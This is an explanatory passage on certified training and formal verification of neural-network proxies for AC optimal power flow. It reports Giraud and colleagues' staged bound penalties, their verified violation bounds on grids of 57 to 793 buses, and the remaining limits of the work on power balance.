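Giraud and colleagues verified networks over the whole operating range, with every active and reactive load varying between 60% and 100% of nominal. Ordinary networks' bounds were too large to be useful over this range, so the researchers trained networks to have small bounds. Bound propagation consists of differentiable operations, so gradient descent can reduce a certified bound in the same way as a prediction error. The researchers' training loss included a penalty equal to the average certified violation across all components of each type, such as all lines.

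The penalty has to be quick to compute because training evaluates it repeatedly. They used linear bounds without tuning the slopes or splitting, and McCormick bounds for the products. They replaced the square root in the magnitude of a voltage or current with linear pieces. For example, a voltage with real and imaginary parts of 0.8 and 0.6 has a magnitude of 1. Their upper formula adds 0.414 times the smaller part to the larger one and gives 1.049. Their lower formula takes the larger of 0.8 and (0.8 + 0.6)/√2, which gives 0.990. Neither formula is off by more than about 8%.

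They introduced the penalties in stages over 1,000 passes through the training data:

1. For the first 50 passes, the network learned from solved examples and ordinary penalties for violations.
2. From pass 50, certified bounds on voltages and line currents entered the loss.
3. From pass 300, bounds on generators' active and reactive power joined them, and the McCormick bounds were tightened every 50 passes.

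The order matters because power is a product of voltage and current, so narrowing their ranges first makes the bounds on power much tighter. After 500 passes, they also set half of the weights to zero, which further helps verification.

After training, they ran α,β-CROWN, including GenBaB, on the original nonlinear formulas. For networks that predict the voltage at every bus, the certified worst-case violations changed as follows, with the ordinary network first and the specially trained one second:

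| Buses | Generator active power, per unit | Generator reactive power, per unit | Line current, per unit | Bus voltage, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 63.06 → 3.90 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 |
| 118 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 69.34 → 2.53 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 1.32 → 0.38 |
| 300 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 314.31 → 9.22 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 2.73 → 0.37 |
| 793 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 3,559 → 6.72 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 53.0 → 0.35 |

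Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first verification of all operational constraints for large AC-OPF proxies. "Verification" here means a guaranteed upper bound on each violation, and in this table that bound is zero only for the line limits on the 57-bus system. A voltage that could be 0.35 per unit outside its limits is far from acceptable, and they acknowledge that this bound may have to fall before operators can use such neural networks widely.

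The penalty also averages over components, so a few can still have large violations. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the certified generator violations were below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but the worst was 10.83%.

For networks that predict generator outputs and voltages, the paper could certify only those quantities. The certified voltage violation fell to at most 0.10 per unit on every grid and to zero on the 118-bus grid. The active power violation fell from 2.37 to 1.31 per unit on the 57-bus grid and from 38.86 to 4.11 on the 793-bus grid. The paper reports that this violation fell by at least 55%, but its figures give about 45% on the 57-bus and 300-bus grids.

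A lower ceiling does not necessarily mean a safer network. On the 57-bus grid, the special training cut the ceiling on active power violations from 68.89 to 0.73 per unit, but the worst violation among 5,000 test cases rose from 0.10 to 0.30. On the 118-bus grid, the worst tested violation rose from 1.21 to 1.48. Giraud and colleagues argue that the trained networks have learned the feasible solutions more precisely. The test results do not consistently support this, and part of the improvement may come from networks that are easier to bound. The lower ceiling is still valuable, because an operator can plan for a violation of up to 0.73 per unit but not 68.89.

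The loss of accuracy was small by most measures. For the voltage-predicting networks, the score for closeness to the optimal cost fell from 99.9% to 98.8% on the 118-bus system and from 97.8% to 95.8% on the 300-bus system. It stayed the same on the 57-bus system and rose from 97.4% to 98.8% on the 793-bus system. The score did not change for the networks that predict generator outputs. Training the largest voltage-predicting network took 28.3 hours instead of 19.9.

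Some grids remain difficult because they have lines with very low impedance, which turn a small voltage difference into a large current. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line on which a voltage error of 0.01 per unit becomes a current error of about 50 per unit. If a verifier can bound the voltages only to within 0.01 per unit, its range for the current is very wide, and the McCormick bounds on power loosen in proportion.

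### How each approach treats power balance

| Approach | Power balance | Largest grid tested | Loads covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite relaxation of a power flow surrogate | exact: the equations define the injections | 200 buses | 50–150% of nominal |
| ml4acopf | a mismatch that must stay below a threshold | 201 loads | a range around one load profile |
| Networks that predict all voltages | a mismatch with no certificate | 793 buses | 60–100% of nominal |
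| Networks that predict generator outputs and voltages | left to a later power flow calculation | 793 buses | 60–100% of nominal |

The semidefinite method can treat power balance as exact because its neural network takes voltages as input, and any set of voltages determines the injections. A proxy takes loads as input, so the power flow equations must be added as constraints linking its predicted dispatch to the unknown voltages. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis outline this extension, relaxing the equations in the same way as the objective, but do not test it. The relaxed equations would also admit states that no real grid can reach, so the bounds would be valid but might be pessimistic.

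In ml4acopf, the verifier tries to prove power balance, but a proof shows only that the mismatch stays below the chosen threshold. The verifier checks the line limits as a separate property, using the predicted voltages and angles. An operator therefore needs both results, and also some margin on the lines because power balance is proved only to within a tolerance.

The voltage-predicting networks have the same weakness, and they have no certificate for the mismatch. Special training tightened the bounds on the limits, but on the largest grid, with 793 buses, it left the network further from serving the requested loads. The average load-by-load mismatch rose from 10.5% to 15.1% in active power and from 18.3% to 28.0% in reactive power. The mismatch in total active power rose from 0.8% to 1.3%, above the 1% that Giraud and colleagues consider acceptable. On 300 buses, however, the load-by-load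 mismatch fell slightly.

Giraud and colleagues suggest that an operator could clamp any generator output that exceeds its limit, since generators are controllable. But clamping changes the power flows, so the certified bounds on line currents and voltages would no longer apply to the grid's actual state.

Networks that predict generator outputs avoid the mismatch by leaving the balancing to a conventional solver. They are still 40 to 140 times faster than solving AC-OPF, compared with 6,780 to 60,397 times for networks that predict voltages. Because the solver calculates the line flows and the remaining voltages, a verifier could certify them only with guaranteed bounds on the solution of the power flow equations for every predicted dispatch. Giraud and colleagues plan to investigate this.
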